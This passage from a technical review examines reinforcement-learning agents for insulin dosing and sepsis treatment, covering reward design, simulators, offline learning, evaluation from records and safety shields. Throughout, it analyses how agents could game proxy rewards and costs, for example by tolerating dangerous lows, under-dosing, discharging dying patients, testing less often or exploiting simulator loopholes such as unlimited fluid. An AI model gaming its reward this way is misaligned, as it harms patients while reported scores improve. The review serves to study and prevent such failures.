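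That work also compared several candidate rewards by checking how closely each one's daily total followed clinical measures. This is an easy and sensible way to catch a reward unrelated to health. But a hackable proxy would pass the check, because by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition such a proxy correlates with the true reward until an agent optimises it.

The reward in *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* varies with how severe the high or low glucose is. Its designers chose it by experiment to increase time in range and reduce hypoglycaemia.

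| Glucose reading, mg/dL | Reward |
|---|---|
| 90 to 140 | 1 |
| 70 to 90, or 140 to 180 | 0.1 |
| 250 | −0.75 |
| 50 | −0.8 |
| below 30, or above 300 | −1 |

A policy that keeps glucose at 160 mg/dL all day has a perfect time in range and earns an average reward of 0.1 per step. A second policy that keeps glucose at 115 for 90% of the day and at 50 for the other 10% earns 0.82, although it spends ten times the recommended maximum time below 54. The bonus for the middle of the range is large enough to outweigh dangerous lows. This comparison shows only that the formula would have given the trained agents an incentive to behave this way, not that they did.

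Extra reward terms can close such gaps but create new ones. In Kwon and colleagues' simulator, the agent chooses insulin doses, meals and exercise, and one term penalises inaction while glucose is above 180 mg/dL. At 280 mg/dL, the penalty is half a point. Any dose, meal or exercise avoids it, even a tiny dose of insulin or a snack. Another term encourages the agent to spread its actions across the day, which could work against a patient who needs most of the help at breakfast. Other parts of the reward may outweigh these incentives, but with so many hand-set terms, it is hard to know without testing.

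Money is a particularly risky proxy for health. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes an insulin reward in which one unit of insulin costs about 2.5 times as much as one step of hypoglycaemia, and high glucose, as described, costs nothing. The cheapest plan is therefore to give no insulin, which avoids insulin-related lows but lets the patient drift towards ketoacidosis.

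The same work also describes a glucose reward in terms of health goals. The agent must avoid death and dangerous glucose levels, and should use less insulin only when two strategies lead to similar glucose levels. This is much closer to how a clinician would reason than putting a price on each unit of insulin, which lets the agent trade health for money at a fixed rate.

### Survival as the reward

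Rewarding survival directly avoids surrogates but gives the agent only one piece of information per patient. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a natural candidate for this reward because many patients die within weeks. But if a better treatment rule lowered the death rate from 20% to 19%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 25,000 patients per rule, and an agent has thousands of possible rules to compare.

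Late outcomes are also hard to score. If the agent chooses a treatment every four hours with a discount factor of 0.99, a death on day 90 counts for 0.4% of its full weight in the score of the first decision. The designer can switch off discounting, but then everything that happens to the patient over those 90 days adds noise to that score.

If the records count every patient who leaves hospital alive as a survivor, an agent that controls discharge could improve its score by sending home patients who are about to die.

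Blood pressure responds to treatment within minutes, so a designer might reward it instead of survival. Drugs that narrow the blood vessels raise blood pressure, but too much of them can starve tissues of blood. An agent rewarded only for blood pressure would have no reason to limit the dose. Rewarding both survival and blood pressure gives faster feedback than rewarding survival alone, but the designer then has to decide how much a change in blood pressure should count relative to a death. Giving blood pressure too much weight brings back the incentive to overuse the drugs.

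Even a well-established surrogate for health can fail when an agent optimizes it far enough. Very strict glucose control, for instance, may raise mortality in some patients with type 2 diabetes. An agent rewarded for lowering glucose will keep doing so until its reward stops rising, even if that is past the sensible point where a clinician would usually stop.

### Do cost limits solve the problem?

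Designers can use constrained reinforcement learning to limit harm that a reward might encourage. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this "simply shifts the difficulty" from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights.

Their insulin example supports their argument. Suppose the money-saving agent also had to meet the earlier limit of 11 readings a day below 70 mg/dL. The agent gives too little insulin, which causes few lows, so it would meet the limit easily. The multiplier would fall to zero, and PPO-Lagrangian would train like ordinary PPO on the proxy. A second limit on readings above 250 mg/dL would catch the under-dosing, but only a designer who had thought of that problem would add it.

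The early-death error can also occur in the cost, because an episode's total cost stops growing when the episode ends. If a patient has 8 low readings and then dies at step 40, the day's total is 8, which is within the limit of 11. A patient who survives the day with 20 low readings exceeds the limit. The constraint therefore favours the death unless the designer adds cost for the missing steps or sets a separate limit for death.

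The way a hospital collects data can cause a similar problem. On a ward without continuous monitors, the cost can count only the lows that a blood test finds. An agent that also decides when to test could reduce its cost by testing less often, and the hospital's records would show an improvement.

Cost limits still have an advantage over rewards. An agent gains nothing by pushing its cost far below the limit, so it has less incentive to exploit flaws in the cost function than flaws in the reward. A limit on low blood glucose would also have ruled out the policy that spent 10% of its day at 50 mg/dL. But training still pushes the agent towards any behaviour that increases the reward and isn't counted in the cost.

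An occupancy penalty covers some of what a cost limit misses, because the designer doesn't have to name the harm in advance. If under-dosing moves patients into glucose levels that are rare under current care, the penalty rises even without a rule against under-dosing. But the penalty also discourages rare states that are good for patients, and it does little to prevent harm in common ones. For example, if current care already wakes patients several times a night with pump alarms, and neither the reward nor the cost counts lost sleep, an agent could wake them somewhat more often without raising the penalty much.

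A designer can therefore combine explicit limits for known harms with an occupancy penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. The team should also judge the trained policy on outcomes that neither the reward nor the costs include, such as sleep, total insulin use and the longest stretch of high glucose. If the proxy score rises while those outcomes get worse, the agent is probably exploiting the reward.

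## Where can a medical agent practise, if not on patients?

PPO learns from data that its current policy has just generated, so a patient or a simulator has to respond to its doses throughout training. At the start, those doses are close to random. Doctors randomise patients in clinical trials only between treatments that experts consider reasonable, which rules out giving a random insulin dose every five minutes. The agent can instead practise on a simulator built from known physiology, or on one that a neural network has learned from patient records. Researchers can also replace PPO with an offline method, which learns from the records directly.

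Even without the ethical objection, patients couldn't supply enough practice. *G2P2C* (Hettiarachchi, Malagutti and colleagues, 2024) trained PPO agents for 800,000 five-minute steps per virtual patient, which is 7.6 years of continuous dosing.

Old records can't simply replace fresh data. PPO could treat the clinicians as its "old policy" and take a few steps towards the doses that did better than expected. But once a good dose's probability ratio passes the edge of the clip range, it stops contributing to the update, and PPO needs a new batch from the changed policy. The ratio's denominator is also a problem, because it is the clinician's probability of giving the recorded dose. Hospitals don't record that probability, so researchers would have to estimate it.

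### Simulators built from physiology

Diabetes researchers have an unusually good simulator, the UVA/Padova model. It uses equations to describe how glucose and insulin move through the body, and it comes with 30 virtual patients. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for animal studies.

Hettiarachchi and colleagues used an open-source version with ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents, who ate 180 grams of carbohydrate a day in the tests. As in Fox and colleagues' set-up, the agents received only past glucose readings and insulin doses. Hettiarachchi and colleagues compared them with the conventional treatment, basal-bolus dosing, which combines a constant background dose with an extra dose before each meal. It requires the patient to announce each meal and estimate its carbohydrates.

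G2P2C is PPO with two extra steps after each ordinary update. In the first, the policy network also learns to predict the next glucose reading. The second begins once the typical prediction error is below 15 mg/dL. The algorithm uses the predictions to simulate several possible half-hours from each recorded state, then makes the first dose of the best one more likely. This gives the policy a short-term check that doesn't depend on the critic learning the delayed effect of every dose.

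In the table, a failure is a simulated day on which glucose left the range from 39 to 600 mg/dL. Either extreme is life-threatening.

| Method | Adults: time in range | Adults: failures | Adolescents: time in range | Adolescents: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basal-bolus, exact carbohydrates | 71.0% | 0.39% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Basal-bolus, realistic errors | 69.8% | 0.35% | 70.2% | 0% |
| PPO | 69.1% | 2.79% | 63.7% | 4.93% |
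| G2P2C | 72.7% | 1.62% | 64.3% | 1.48% |
| Soft actor-critic | 61.8% | 59.49% | 65.6% | 82.06% |

PPO nearly matched conventional treatment in adults without any help from the patient, and G2P2C slightly exceeded it, but both failed far more often. PPO produced a life-threatening day about once every 36 days in adults and once every 20 in adolescents. G2P2C reduced this to about once every two months, while conventional dosing with realistic errors failed only once every 286 days in adults and never in 15,000 simulated days in adolescents. A device that endangers its user six times a year would not be acceptable, even if it slightly improved average glucose.

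These conditions also favour the agents, because Hettiarachchi and colleagues trained a separate agent for each virtual patient and tested it on that same patient.

Soft actor-critic failed in 13.3% of tests in *Offline reinforcement learning for safer blood glucose control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2023), although Fox and colleagues got good results with the same algorithm. One possible reason is that the studies tested different copies of the policy. Emerson, Guy and McConville tested the final copy from training, while earlier studies kept the copy that scored best in validation runs. Keeping the best copy is sensible if the policy stops learning before release, but it doesn't protect a patient whose agent keeps learning during treatment.

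Hakhverdyan, Mesbahi and White (2025), in *Adaptive PID Control for Setpoint Tracking Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested PPO in a simpler glucose simulator. They started without randomness, then added some, and then moved the trained policies to other virtual patients. Standard PPO struggled even in relatively simple settings. It became significantly more stable and performed better when it tuned a PID controller, a type many insulin pumps already use, instead of choosing the dose itself.

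The controller adds up the same three kinds of term as the PID multiplier, applied to glucose, and PPO only chooses their weights. Suppose the weight on the current gap from the target is 0.01 units per mg/dL and glucose is 60 mg/dL too high. This term then contributes 0.6 units of insulin. If PPO raises the weight to 0.012, the contribution rises to 0.72 units. With any positive weight, this term gives more insulin when glucose is higher. A network that outputs doses directly has to learn that rule from experience, and can lose it again if training collapses. The drawback is that the agent can only find dosing patterns that a PID controller can produce.

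Emerson and colleagues note that almost all diabetes simulators leave out exercise, stress and illness, so an agent that has practised only in one of these has never dosed a patient who has a fever or has just gone for a run.

### Learning from records without PPO

An offline method can't try doses that are missing from the records, so its critic has to estimate their value. Some of those estimates will be too high by chance, and an agent that chooses the dose with the highest estimate will favour the overestimated ones.

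Emerson and colleagues compared three methods that guard against this. TD3-BC trains two critics, uses the lower of their estimates, and penalises the policy for departing from the recorded doses. BCQ restricts the policy to doses similar to those in the records. CQL lowers the critic's estimates for unfamiliar doses. Each agent learned from 208 days of simulated records, in which a PID controller tuned to the patient had set the background insulin.

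| Method | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| PID controller that produced the records | 61.6% | 0.4% |
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% |
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% |

TD3-BC increased time in range by about 53 minutes a day without more low readings, and none of the three offline methods had a failure. These figures aren't comparable with G2P2C's because the meals differed, the mealtime doses came from a standard calculator, and the agents had information about carbohydrates. Emerson and colleagues say this information may explain part of the improvement over the PID controller.

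About 100 days of records were enough for TD3-BC to outperform the PID controller, but three weeks were not. The quality of the records mattered more than the quantity. When TD3-BC was trained on records from the 20th-best PID settings, it still outperformed the controller, but its time in range was 13.2 percentage points lower, and its time below range 8.1 points higher, than with records from the best settings.

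The records were also more informative than a hospital's would be, because Emerson and colleagues added random variation to the controller's doses so that the agents could learn what different doses do. An ordinary pump follows fixed rules and gives nearly the same dose in the same situation, so its logs contain little evidence about other doses. Offline learning therefore still benefits from some experimentation, even if another controller does it. Emerson and colleagues also used a simulator to test the agents, though not to train them.

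Emerson and colleagues cite earlier work by Fox in which offline agents did worse than an agent trained in an imperfect simulator of one adult. This suggests that a flawed simulator can sometimes be more useful than records alone, and it is a reason to try building one from the records.

### MedGym: 770 simulators learned from records

Sepsis affects many organs at once, so its physiology is harder to describe in equations than that of glucose and insulin. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) learns sepsis simulators from MIMIC-III, a public database of more than 40,000 intensive-care admissions.

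Each simulator tracks six measurements: two of blood oxygen, plus bilirubin, consciousness, urine output and lactate. Lactate builds up when tissues don't get enough oxygen. The agent controls the patient's oxygen supply, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. If $x$ stands for the six measurements and $u$ for the treatment, the model is

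$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f_{\text{physiology}}(x,u) + f_{\text{network}}(x,u)$$

The first term contains simple equations, such as one that makes lactate fall when the patient receives fluid. The second is a neural network that corrects these equations to fit the records. Another network learns to predict the combined rate of change, so the simulator can run quickly over any interval. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate model with about 50,000 parameters to each of 770 patients, using only that patient's record.

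They divided the patients into seven cohorts of 110, and each cohort into clusters of 11 patients with similar models. They used ten patients in each cluster for training and one for testing, which gave 70 test patients in total. They then built a shared simulator for each cluster from its ten training patients, and one for each whole cohort from all 100 of its training patients.

For one test patient, Wang and colleagues compared 130 hours of simulation with the real record. The normalised squared error was 0.314 for the patient's own model, 0.784 for the cluster model and 0.846 for the population model. By the usual definition of this error, always predicting the average of each measurement would score 1, so the cluster and population models did only slightly better than that. The patient's own model had already been fitted to the whole record, so its score overstates how well it would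 predict new data. When it was fitted to only the first 70% of the record, it still followed the main trends in the rest.

The agent made 20 decisions over four days. Its reward penalised vasopressor use and organ failure, which Wang and colleagues measured with a version of the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), where higher is worse. There were three safety limits, on lactate, blood oxygen and vasopressor dose, and the cost at each decision was the number of limits the patient was breaking. The average cost per decision was capped at 0.1, equivalent to two violations in four days.

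Wang and colleagues trained each PPO policy for 200,000 decisions, equivalent to about 110 patient-years. They tested every policy on the test patient's own simulator, regardless of which simulator the policy had trained on. The main results are for TRPO-Lagrangian, but an appendix covers PPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Each cell in the table below gives the average SOFA score, then the share of time with lactate under 4 mmol/L, for decisions at fixed intervals.

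| Simulator used for training | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's own | 5.75, 91.1% | 5.74, 97.7% | 6.41, 97.5% |
| Cluster | 7.85, 89.0% | 7.43, 89.4% | 7.23, 91.5% |
| Population | 8.33, 89.6% | 7.96, 90.8% | 7.96, 89.2% |

When the agent trained on the patient's own simulator, the cost limit reduced the time with high lactate from 8.6 hours to 2.2 without worsening the SOFA score. The limit hardly changed the safe time when the agent trained on a shared simulator. PPO-Lagrangian can adjust its multiplier only to the costs it observes in training, and a shared simulator predicts an individual patient's costs badly.

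In a second test with 15 patients and different groupings, the limit seemed to make results worse. PPO-Lagrangian agents trained on the population simulator kept lactate safe 65.5% of the time, compared with 73.4% for plain PPO. That gap could be chance, since each policy had a single seed and a few patients who started with high lactate dominated the averages. The benefit on the patient's own simulator is more credible because it also appeared with TRPO and when the agent chose its own timing.

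The individual results are an upper bound that no hospital could reach for a new patient, because they require a model of the patient's whole illness before treatment starts. Assigning a patient to a cluster also requires that model. The tables compare the policies only with one another, so they don't show whether any policy would beat the treatment the patients actually received.

Wang and colleagues also trained offline agents in MedGym, using records that TRPO-Lagrangian had generated on each patient's simulator. On ten test patients, the recorded policy had a final SOFA score of 5.16. A version of CQL with an extra penalty for straying from the data scored 5.82 and kept lactate safe 99.9% of the time. A deep Q-network with no such protection did worse, at 7.81 and 83.7%, and chose the treatments furthest from the records. The ranking supports Emerson and colleagues' choice of cautious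 methods, although here too the recorded policy was much better than a designer could count on.

### How a policy exploits a simulator's mistakes

A simulator that is accurate on average can still produce a bad policy, because training searches for whatever scores best in the simulator. Suppose 20 treatment plans each have a true return of −100, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 10. The plan that looks best will typically score about −81, and the agent selects it because the simulator overestimates its return. PPO tries far more than 20 plans, and each update makes it choose overestimated plans more often.

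MedGym's sepsis equations contain a loophole of this kind. Extra fluid raises blood oxygen, lowers lactate and increases urine output in the equations. It does no direct harm, and neither the reward nor the cost penalises it. An agent trained only on these equations would do best by always giving the maximum amount of fluid. In a real patient, too much fluid can collect in the lungs and make it harder for oxygen to enter the blood.

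The neural network could correct this, but only if the patient's record includes periods of heavy fluid use. Even then, confounding by indication could bias the network, because clinicians tend to give the most fluid to the sickest patients. A designer who notices the problem can fix the equations. Wang and colleagues' second simulator, for dangerously low blood pressure, does include oxygen loss from fluid congestion.

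The equations may also do less to keep the simulator realistic than their name suggests. Wang and colleagues say that their training schedule shifts emphasis towards physical consistency, but the weight on agreement with the equations falls from 0.1 to 0.02. The weight on matching the recorded changes falls proportionally less, from 20 to 5, so the equations also become less important relative to the data.

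PPO's clipping doesn't protect against simulator errors, just as it doesn't protect against reward errors. The occupancy penalty from the previous section would help, since a learned simulator usually has the least data on states that are rare under current care. Another defence is to train several simulators on different parts of the records and reduce the reward where their predictions differ. This fails when the simulators all make the same mistake, as they would if they used the same fluid equation and it was wrong.

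### Limiting lactate without losing treatment benefit

A cost limit can also prevent some exploits. In a companion paper, *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) tested whether limiting lactate makes treatment less effective. In their simulator of one sepsis patient, the agent could make at most eight decisions, each time choosing the treatment and when to decide next. None of the agents used PPO.

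| Method | Lactate limit in training | Average SOFA | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | yes | 7.85 | 100% |
| PCPO, a variant of CPO | yes | 7.92 | 99.6% |
| TRPO | no | 8.59 | 3.2% |
| Soft actor-critic | no | 8.92 | 25.8% |

The limit didn't reduce treatment benefit, and organ-failure scores were lower under the constrained agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that the limit kept the policy away from treatments that improve the reward briefly but leave the patient unstable.

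Another possible explanation is that limiting lactate and improving the SOFA score are nearly the same goal. In MedGym's equations, high lactate reduces consciousness and urine output and raises bilirubin, all of which make the score worse. If the companion simulator works the same way, the two goals could conflict only a little. A limit on fluid might have been a harder test.

The result also depended on timing. When decisions came at equal intervals, CPO stayed safe in only 0.6% of runs, hardly more than TRPO without a limit. "Safe" meant lactate below 8.5 mmol/L, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that values above 4 are associated with significantly higher mortality. Lactate averaged 6.23 mmol/L in the set of CPO runs that all counted as safe.

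### Why records can't easily validate a new policy

An agent can learn a policy from a simulator or from records, but before trying it on patients, a hospital would like to know how well it would have done in the past. Estimating this from records is called *off-policy evaluation*. The basic difficulty is that a record contains the outcome of the treatment the patient received, not of a different one the new policy might have chosen. Wang and colleagues point out in *MedGym* that a second set of records doesn't solve this because it has the same gap.

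The standard statistical remedy, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the new policy's. For $n$ patients with returns $G_i$, the estimated return is

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{clinician}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The fraction is the same probability ratio as in PPO, which applies it to one decision at a time and discourages values far from 1. Here the ratios for all the decisions in a patient's treatment are multiplied together, and nothing keeps them near 1.

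If the new policy always picks one treatment for a given patient state, a patient's weight is zero if clinicians departed from its choice even once. Suppose clinicians match its choice 70% of the time, independently at each of 20 decisions. Treatment then matches throughout for $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.08%, of patients, which is about eight in a database of 10,000. If 20% of those eight die, the evaluation of the policy depends on one or two deaths.

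With 90% agreement, about 1,200 patients would remain, but a policy that close to current practice has less room to improve on it. The more a policy differs from what clinicians do, the less we can learn about it from their records. Methods that rescale the weights or score parts of a history make the estimate steadier, but they add bias or further assumptions.

Researchers can avoid the vanishing sample by using a model to predict the missing outcomes. Li, Liu and Kang (2026) did this in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* for a policy that adjusts the strength of herbal treatment in a chronic bowel disease. They trained the policy with a different kind of reinforcement learning from PPO. They used the model and 4,141 transitions between clinic visits to estimate an average reward of 0.552 for the learned policy and 0.063 for the clinicians.

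Part of this apparently enormous gap may reflect how the reward is defined rather than worse health among the clinicians' patients. The reward penalises stronger treatment in patients whose disease is quiet, and the clinicians weren't working to that formula. The difference in remission was smaller. When the clinician's choice matched the policy's, 70.0% of patients were in remission at the next visit, compared with 59.6% when it didn't. Even this difference could arise because clinicians and the policy agree more often about patients who are easy to treat.

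### The AI Clinician

Intensive care has a strong reason to learn from patient records. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 9% of treatment recommendations in the field rest on randomised trials. The best-known attempt to do so is the AI Clinician, a system for treating sepsis that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2018.

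The AI Clinician's designers took about 17,000 admissions from MIMIC-III and sorted the patients' conditions into 750 groups. Every four hours, a patient could receive one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The designers counted how often each combination led from one group to another, and the resulting table amounts to a very coarse learned simulator. They then calculated the best policy for that table without PPO, using survival as the reward.

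The AI Clinician was evaluated on a second database, with about 79,000 admissions to other American hospitals. Its treatments had a higher estimated value than the doctors'. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

Confounding by indication can badly distort the mortality comparison. Suppose half of all patients have mild sepsis and receive low doses, and 10% of them die. The other half have severe sepsis and receive high doses, and 50% of them die. A policy that recommends low doses for everyone would appear to save many lives, because only 10% of the patients whose treatment matched it died, compared with 50% of the rest. But it would undertreat the patients who need treatment most. Researchers try to correct for severity, but they can correct only for what the records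 contain.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues warned that estimates of a policy's quality can mislead because of how researchers summarise a patient's history, how much the estimates vary, and confounding in simpler comparisons. Komorowski and Celi were co-authors, so the warning didn't come only from opponents of the approach.

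Because the AI Clinician summarises patients into 750 groups, two patients with similar blood pressure and lactate can fall into the same group even if one has already received several litres of fluid and the other none. The policy then has to recommend the same dose for both. In 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues examined the system's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment at all.

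The records can't settle whether the AI Clinician's policy was worse than the doctors'. Similar estimates were common at the time. Liu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of reinforcement learning in intensive care. One study estimated that keeping glucose in the ranges its policy recommended would reduce 90-day mortality in sepsis from 31% to 24.7%. That estimate came from simulated patient histories and rested on the assumption that the link between the policy's scores and survival was causal. Liu and colleagues concluded that the field needed validation in real clinical settings.

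### Evidence from patients

Six years after that review, Li and colleagues also ended their study by calling for prospective evaluation, which means testing the policy on new patients who receive its recommendations. They checked their relapse predictions on 96 patients from another hospital, but predicting who will relapse is a different task from choosing a treatment that prevents it.

At least one small trial has tested a learned treatment policy on patients. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (*Nature Medicine*, 2023), researchers trained an agent on a patient model learned from hospital records, then used it to recommend insulin doses for 16 inpatients. The patients' average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL). The trial had no control group, so part of the improvement could have come from hospital meals and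 closer attention. It shows that a policy trained in a learned simulator can be tried under supervision, but 16 patients are too few to reliably detect a rare dangerous dose. If such a dose harmed one patient in 50, there would be about a 72% chance that none of the 16 were harmed.

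## Does a policy that was safe in training stay safe with new patients?

In simulation, a policy that was safe in training usually does not stay safe with new patients. Kwon and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms on virtual patients that were not used in training. Seven of the eight had learned to control glucose, and all seven did clearly worse on the new patients. Adding a filter that forecasts the effect of each dose made up the loss for some of them, including PPO-Lagrangian. But the filter's safety theorem requires much more accurate forecasts than the filter made for new patients.

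### One training patient, nine new ones

In Kwon and colleagues' simulator, the agent can recommend a dose of insulin, a meal, both or neither every five minutes. Any background insulin runs at a fixed rate. The benchmark covers type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with a pump, and type 2 without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. In type 2, the body still makes some insulin but responds to it weakly.

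For each of the nine combinations, the researchers trained every algorithm on a single virtual patient for 5 million steps, or nearly 48 years of dosing. They then tested the policies, without further learning, for seven days on each of nine other patients from the same group. The results are averages over three seeds.

| Algorithm | Time in range: training patient | Time in range: new patients | Risk index: training patient | Risk index: new patients |
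|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

The risk index is zero at about 112 mg/dL, 7.7 at either 70 or 180, and 18.5 at 54. PPO-Lagrangian's time in range fell by 10 percentage points, which is almost two and a half more hours a day outside the range. PCPO failed even on its training patient, so its results are not evidence about generalisation.

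The size of the gap is harder to interpret than its direction. The longer test doesn't explain it, because the training patients' scores also come from seven-day runs. But the first patient in each group may be easier to treat than the other nine. To find out how much of the gap this explains, someone would have to train a policy on each test patient and compare the scores. The tables give clinical measures instead of the cost that the algorithms constrained, so they don't show how often a policy exceeded its cost limit of 100 on a new patient. The average of 75% is still above the clinical target of 70%, but an average over nine patients can hide one who does very badly.

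### Why a limit met with one patient can fail with another

Expected cost depends on the patient's body as well as the policy. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers the training patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the policy has learned to give two units when glucose is 200. Glucose then falls to 100. If a new patient's glucose falls by 75 per unit, the same dose lowers it to 50, which is level 2 hypoglycaemia. If it falls by only 30 per unit, the dose lowers it to 140.

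Kwon and colleagues' policies cannot detect the difference because their inputs include current glucose and active insulin, but not the patient's sensitivity to insulin or a record of how earlier doses worked. The simulator scales each dose to the patient's maximum, which partly corrects for body size. This correction matters because the children weigh between 24 and 45 kg, but two children of the same weight can still respond differently.

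Constrained training also tends to leave no safety margin. If riskier dosing earns more reward, PPO-Lagrangian pushes the policy towards its cost limit, and the policy can then exceed that limit with a slightly more sensitive patient.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, put a bound on how much can go wrong. They wrote it for robots that move from a simulator to the real world, but the same argument works for two patients:

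$$J_C^{\text{new}}(\pi) \;\le\; J_C^{\text{train}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D(s,a)\big]$$

$D(s,a)$ is the distance between the two patients' next states after the same action in the same state. The bound averages this distance over the states and actions the policy encounters in training. $L$ is the most that future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction equals $99L$. Suppose the patients' next readings differ by 2 mg/dL on average, and each mg/dL can change the expected number of future low readings by 0.05. The new patient could then have up to $99 \times 0.05 \times 2 = 9.9$ more low readings (discounted) than the training patient, so a small mismatch at each step can use up nearly all of a limit of 11. The bound is a worst case, and nobody can calculate it in advance, because $D$ depends on a patient the developer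 hasn't met.

### Would more training patients help?

Kwon and colleagues used one training patient to imitate a setting where data are scarce. Their simulator has 30 virtual patients, ten in each age group, and a developer could train on most of them. Doing so would probably narrow the ten-point gap, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. The gap could widen again with real patients, because the nine test patients obey the same equations as the training patient and, in the main experiments, always follow the agent's advice.

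*Domain randomisation*, which means training across many variants of a simulator, is standard in robotics. When there is a cost limit, the usual version applies it only to the average cost over all variants, so a few virtual patients can still come to serious harm. In practice, policies trained with domain randomisation often break safety limits, according to As and colleagues.

One remedy raises the cost of actions whose results are uncertain. At each step, the algorithm simulates the action in several variants of the simulator and adds a penalty proportional to how much the predicted next states differ. PPO-Lagrangian can then train on the adjusted cost without any other change. The resulting policies stayed within their safety limits on two real robots. The method would need adapting for insulin, because a dose hardly affects the next glucose reading. Virtual patients who respond very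 differently over three hours would show nearly the same change in glucose after five minutes, so the designer would have to compare longer forecasts or include the insulin in the patient's blood as part of the predicted state.

Another approach is to let the policy adapt. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots whose hidden physical properties changed between episodes. The agent estimates those properties from its recent movements and passes the estimate to the policy as an extra input. Combined with a shield, this led to fewer safety violations than other methods, even for properties outside the training range. An insulin agent could estimate a patient's insulin sensitivity in the same way, but it would have to give some insulin first.

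There is less evidence from diabetes. The agent in *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* (2020) learned by copying a conventional controller, and it generalized to other virtual patients and to days with more and larger snacks. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, trained a controller called TSODE, which doesn't use PPO, on two virtual adults and tested it on a third. For the third adult, their table gives 91.3% time in range with TSODE and 89.3% with a PID controller, so TSODE's advantage is about two percentage points at most. They also report 88.9% for TSODE on this adult and compare it with 75.1% for PID, but that PID figure belongs to one of the training adults. The third adult spent much less time below 70 mg/dL with TSODE (1.7%) than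 with PID (10.0%).

Many researchers expect to adjust the policy for each patient. Fox and colleagues tried fine-tuning a policy trained on another patient. *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes training on a population first, then adapting to each patient with a small data set. *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* groups virtual patients who respond to insulin in similar ways, so that a new patient's agent can practise on a model from the same group. In MedGym, policies trained on shared sepsis models did worse than those trained on the patient's own model, which also favours personal models. All of these methods still need a safe way to treat the patient while the data are being collected.

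### How the predictive shield works

A shield checks the policy's actions during use, so it can adapt to each patient without retraining the policy. Kwon and colleagues' version relies on a forecaster, a neural network that predicts glucose up to two hours ahead. The network produces several basic forecasts and combines them using the weights that best fit some of the patient's recent data. Finding these weights takes one least-squares calculation per patient.

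At each decision, the shield works as follows:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, it makes a rescue snack of about 15 grams of carbohydrate much more likely and penalises every dose of insulin.
2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, it makes no forecast. Small errors in this zone made the shield overreact and recommend snack after snack.
3. If glucose is 80 or above, it takes the policy's most likely insulin doses and pairs each with every possible meal size, including none.
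4. It forecasts glucose for each pair.
5. It flags a pair if the forecast falls below 80 at any point or rises above an upper threshold, which is somewhat below 180.
6. It subtracts a fixed penalty of 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of each flagged pair's probability, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and draws the action from the result.

A separate rule discourages all but the two lowest dose levels while glucose is between 70 and 180.

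Suppose the policy gives a flagged dose with probability 0.60. A penalty of 5 multiplies that dose's weight by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.0067, which lowers its probability to 1% after rescaling. A penalty of 10 lowers it to about 1 in 15,000.

The next table shows PPO-Lagrangian's results on new patients. Variability is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean. Changes are in percentage points, except for the risk index.

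| Setting | Time in range with shield | Change in time in range | Change in risk index | Change in variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 85.6% | +8.05 | −1.79 | −3.21 |
| Type 2 with pump | 93.0% | +14.15 | −2.38 | −5.50 |
| Type 2 without pump | 81.8% | +4.46 | −1.08 | +4.39 |

Averaged over the three settings, the shield brought PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, RCPO and CRPO back to roughly the time in range they had achieved on their training patients. TRPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and CUP regained only part of the time in range they had lost.

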